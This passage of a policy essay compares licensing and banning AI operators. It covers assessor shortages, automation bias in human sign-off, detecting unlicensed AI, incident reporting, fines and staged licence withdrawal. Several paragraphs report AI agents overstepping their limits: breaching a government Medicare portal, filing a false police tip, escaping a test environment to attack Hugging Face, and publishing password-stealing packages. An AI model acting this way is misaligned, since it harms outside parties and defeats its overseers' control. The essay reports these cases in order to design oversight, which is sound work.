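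The shortage of assessors mainly affects AI in regulated products, since biometric systems are the only stand-alone uses that may need an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment allows assessors already approved under product law to examine AI systems, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin. An assessor that hasn't obtained full approval when the period ends would have to stop just as demand was likely to peak.

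Waits for certification can be long, as they have been for medical devices in the EU. The EU brought in stricter device rules in 2021, and assessors had to requalify before they could apply them. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and assessors had issued 1,990 certificates. MedTech Europe, an industry group, reported that year that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. In 2023 the EU moved the deadline for many older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028. An 18-month wait is worse for AI, because the company may have replaced the model before the assessor finishes examining it.

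Trust-scaled licensing adds to the licensing authority's workload because every step needs another decision. Suppose an authority has 40 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and each decision takes 400 hours. It can make 160 decisions a year, so taking 200 systems through four steps each would take five years, not counting reviews of software updates.

Hiring reviewers is also difficult. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives an official figure of over 40 in the safety unit, out of more than 140 staff. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that another 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies. The office competes with other governments for staff. According to Transformer's *Hiring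 struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Britain's AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and hired at least two of the AI Office's people within a year.

Regulators with too few staff have to take companies' word for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

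Postponing the high-risk rules was defensible, because companies would otherwise have faced penalties for failing requirements that nobody had spelled out. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the requirements themselves are excessive and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The delay also gives companies an extra 16 months to start selling products that will be exempt from the rules, and the exemption then gives them a reason not to improve those products. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.)

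An authority could avoid much of this by opening one occupation at a time and issuing only as many licences as its staff can supervise. It could charge application fees, as the FDA has done for new drugs since 1992. While a company waited for a decision, its system would stay on its current step instead of moving up automatically.

### When human sign-off becomes a formality

The early steps of a licence often depend on a person approving each decision. That protects people only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree with the AI. People tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when there is good evidence against it, which psychologists call "automation bias".

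Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong AI suggestions affected 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting how suspicious each scan looked, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 out of 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

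Training reviewers to judge AI advice critically may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with help from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its answers critically. The half who saw only correct advice scored about 85%, while the half who saw deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The study was small and used written cases.

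Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a reliable AI system face the same conditions. As the system improves, they see fewer mistakes and may miss a larger share of them. An authority that assumed a 7% miss rate when the true rate was 30% would underestimate the number of missed errors by a factor of more than four.

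A heavy workload can remove the check that human review is meant to provide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims because the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed them off in batches, so a licensed doctor had still formally made every decision. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Reviewing 300,000 claims at that speed takes 100 hours, whereas spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the two months.

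The best remedy is to test the reviewers as well as the AI, using planted errors like those at the invented water utility. Airport security systems already insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. If one in a hundred cases was a planted error, a reviewer who handled 200 cases a day would face about 40 tests in a month of 20 working days. A good reviewer who missed 5% would fail two of them, and one who missed 30% would fail 12. A month would usually be enough to tell them apart. Planted errors also give reviewers more mistakes to find, which may keep them more alert.

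The licence could also cap the number of cases per reviewer and require a log of the time spent on each. A minimum review time alone is easy to evade, because a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else. For a sample of cases, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's, though this would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Finding AI that nobody licensed

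The authority learns which companies to check from their licence applications, and it may see no obvious sign of a company that doesn't apply. Complaint-based enforcement, like Illinois's, fails when users are happy with the service.

Much professional use of AI happens in private. Blease and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners, and 20% said they used generative AI tools in their work. Of those, more than a quarter used them to suggest diagnoses. These doctors were using AI as an adviser, which no licence for AI operators would cover. But an outside observer can't tell a doctor who thinks about the AI's answer from one who copies it into the patient's record.

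Regulators can look for workloads that no person could manage. One Cigna doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month, or roughly one every ten seconds of a full-time job. An insurance regulator could find that pattern in the claims data without visiting the company. Pharmacy records would also reveal a doctor who signed 3,000 prescriptions a day. A careful company could hide the pattern by spreading the signatures over many doctors, but it would have to pay them and trust them to keep quiet. Confidential reporting channels make relying on their silence riskier, and Fortune reports that the European Commission has launched one for technology workers and another for users.

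Openly downloadable models are harder to control. A developer can see and close the account of a clinic that uses its model over the internet, but it can't see what the clinic does with a copy on its own computers, and no authority can recall downloaded copies. Licensing a model's release would come too late for models already in circulation. The licensing authority would do better to control the places where a decision takes effect. For example, a pharmacy can refuse a prescription with no accountable prescriber, and a court can refuse a filing with no responsible lawyer. This doesn't work for therapy or advice, because the conversation is the whole service and no third party has to approve it.

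A law that covers foreign companies can still be hard to enforce against them. The EU AI Act applies to providers inside or outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. European data-protection authorities have imposed several large fines on Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition based on billions of photographs from the internet. When the Dutch authority added one of €30.5 million in 2024, it noted that the company did not seem to have changed its conduct. Clearview called the decision unenforceable.

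Regulators can reach an AI operator's customers more easily than the operator itself. In 2021, for example, Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. A hospital, insurer or utility has premises, a budget and usually a licence it could lose, so the law should make it responsible for checking that any AI operator it uses is licensed.

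If the customers are private individuals, a state could target their payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the money. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, counterfeit goods and software on offer, so pressure on those banks could disrupt thousands of websites. But a free AI service takes no payments, and blocking it would also cut off its lawful uses.

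### Two slow discoveries in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The government didn't hear about it until September, a delay that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

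The timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) shows several causes of the delay. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach, and found it only while reviewing old activity after a different incident. It then took almost four weeks to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal, by emailing a public inbox. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September, but the agency didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

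A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, providers will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If an Australian version of that rule had covered this breach, the email would have arrived around the end of August, less than two weeks earlier. The law would have to require companies to look for incidents in order to shorten the first eight weeks, and shortening the last 12 days would take a staffed government office with a known address for such reports.

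In the other, less serious case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police couldn't have reported the incident themselves because they had no way of knowing that an AI had sent the tip. A rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves and their company whenever they submit something to an outside website would have helped, at least if the agent had followed it.

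In both cases the developer had the records and staff who understood them. A small clinic using an unlicensed system would probably have neither.

### What companies don't have to report

The EU AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows that this definition fits some AI failures badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack may not count as harm to property, because it broke nothing physical and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects.

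OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The Commission's guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, but they don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Act mostly applies to models on the EU market. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU. This suggests that the reports it had received were incomplete.

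California's 2025 law on frontier models has similar gaps. For three of its four categories of incident, a developer has to report only after physical harm has occurred. If a foreign state stole a model, for example, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The report can be a short description, and the law doesn't empower the state's emergency office to demand a technical investigation.

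LawAI recommends listing events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, and requiring a report whether or not anyone is hurt. It also recommends including near misses, letting the state compel records and testimony, and making developers keep the evidence for five years. These proposals concern frontier models, but the same approach would suit licensed services, where a near miss might be a dangerous prescription renewal that a pharmacist catches in time.

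More reporting duties won't help much if companies fear the consequences of honesty, as Cruise's disclosures to the DMV showed. American aviation has addressed this fear since the 1970s by letting pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported this way within ten days. An AI authority could offer the same protection for prompt reports of honest mistakes. It should still be able to narrow a company's licence if a report shows that the system is unsafe, because doing so protects the public and isn't a punishment.

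### When breaking the rules is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will evade a licence if it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If evasion saves €2 million and the authority catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed €20 million to deter it.

The EU's maximum fines can be too low to deter small companies. Smuha gives the maximum for banned practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes similar fines for developers of general models, along with powers to restrict market access. For small companies, however, the limit for AI systems is whichever figure is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could therefore be fined at most €120,000 for ignoring the high-risk rules.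 If it saved €250,000 a year by not employing clinicians to review its system's decisions, it would save money by breaking the law even if the authority caught it every year.

The lower limit is meant to keep one mistake from destroying a small business, which is reasonable when the mistake is honest. For deliberate evasion, the authority should also be able to take away whatever the company gained from it, which would cost an honest company nothing. The authority could also bar the offender from the work temporarily. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

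Raising the chance of getting caught may deter violations better than raising the fine, since research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. But random inspections cost money every year, while raising the maximum fine costs a legislature nothing, so authorities often end up with high fines and few inspectors.

### Withdrawing a licence from a hospital that needs it

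The threat to withdraw a licence is strongest while a service is small. Once a hospital has reorganised its work around an AI system and let staff go, stopping the system can harm patients as well as the company. Both sides know this, so the company may expect the authority to tolerate faults that would have ended a pilot.

A regulator that orders an essential supplier to stop immediately could cause much the same disruption as the February 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and other transactions for much of American medicine. The attack forced the company to disconnect its systems. In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in getting treatment authorised, and 94% reported a financial effect.

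Since January 2025, EU banks and insurers have had to keep and test exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. An AI licence could require the same. The plan would name who takes over the work, how quickly they can start and which tasks can wait. The authority would see the results of a real drill.

Suppose a hospital group's AI system reports 600 normal X-rays a day on its own, and a radiologist can read 100 a day. Replacing the system would take six radiologists, but the group has kept only two. If the authority withdraws the licence overnight, the backlog grows by 400 X-rays a day and reaches 2,000 after five working days. The backlog will include some X-rays that the AI would have found abnormal and sent to a doctor the same morning.

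A staged withdrawal would avoid most of this. On the first day, the two radiologists would take over the 200 films from the patients most at risk from the fault, and the AI would keep reading the rest under closer audit. The AI's share would shrink each week as the group brought in temporary staff or sent films to other hospitals. The authority should order an immediate stop only if the fault is so dangerous that a late reading by a radiologist is safer than a prompt one by the AI. A water utility can switch at once to a simple automatic controller, so it may have less need for a staged withdrawal.

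The authority can also prevent the problem by letting a licence widen only as far as the fallback allows. If the hospital group had two radiologists and a contract for three more within a week, the AI could report at most about 500 X-rays a day. Companies will object that paying people to stand by cancels much of the saving. Some of those people could spend their time auditing the AI, which the licence requires anyway and which keeps their skills up. The remaining cost is part of using the system safely, and leaving it out of a business case overstates the saving.

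### Which problems weigh more on a licence, and which on a ban

A licence needs far more administration than a ban. The authority must identify a holder, recruit assessors, judge evidence at every step and plan for withdrawal, none of which a ban requires. An early ban also prevents dependence on the systems. A late ban could be more disruptive than withdrawing a licence, because every hospital using any such system would have to stop at once, while an authority can narrow licences one holder at a time.

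Detection is a bigger problem for a ban than for a licensing scheme. Licence holders file logs and incident reports, and they have a commercial reason to report competitors who never applied. Under a ban no lawful AI service exists, so the authority has no such records for comparison. Anyone who still wants the service has to use a general chatbot, an open model or a foreign website. A licence that is too slow or expensive to obtain will push people to the same alternatives.

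Nominal human sign-off can weaken a licence, but it can defeat a ban entirely. A ban usually still lets AI advise, so it works only if a person really makes the decision. If a tired official approves every recommendation in two seconds, the banned system is running the service even though the paperwork shows full compliance. A ban on AI operators therefore needs the same planted errors, caseload limits and audits as the second step of a licence, and these require funding.

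Bans are easiest to enforce where a few large public institutions do the work and keep records of it. Criminal courts, for example, are limited in number, and each judgment carries a judge's name. A ban on chatbots giving marriage advice would be harder to enforce, because millions of people can ask for it at home without an inspector knowing.
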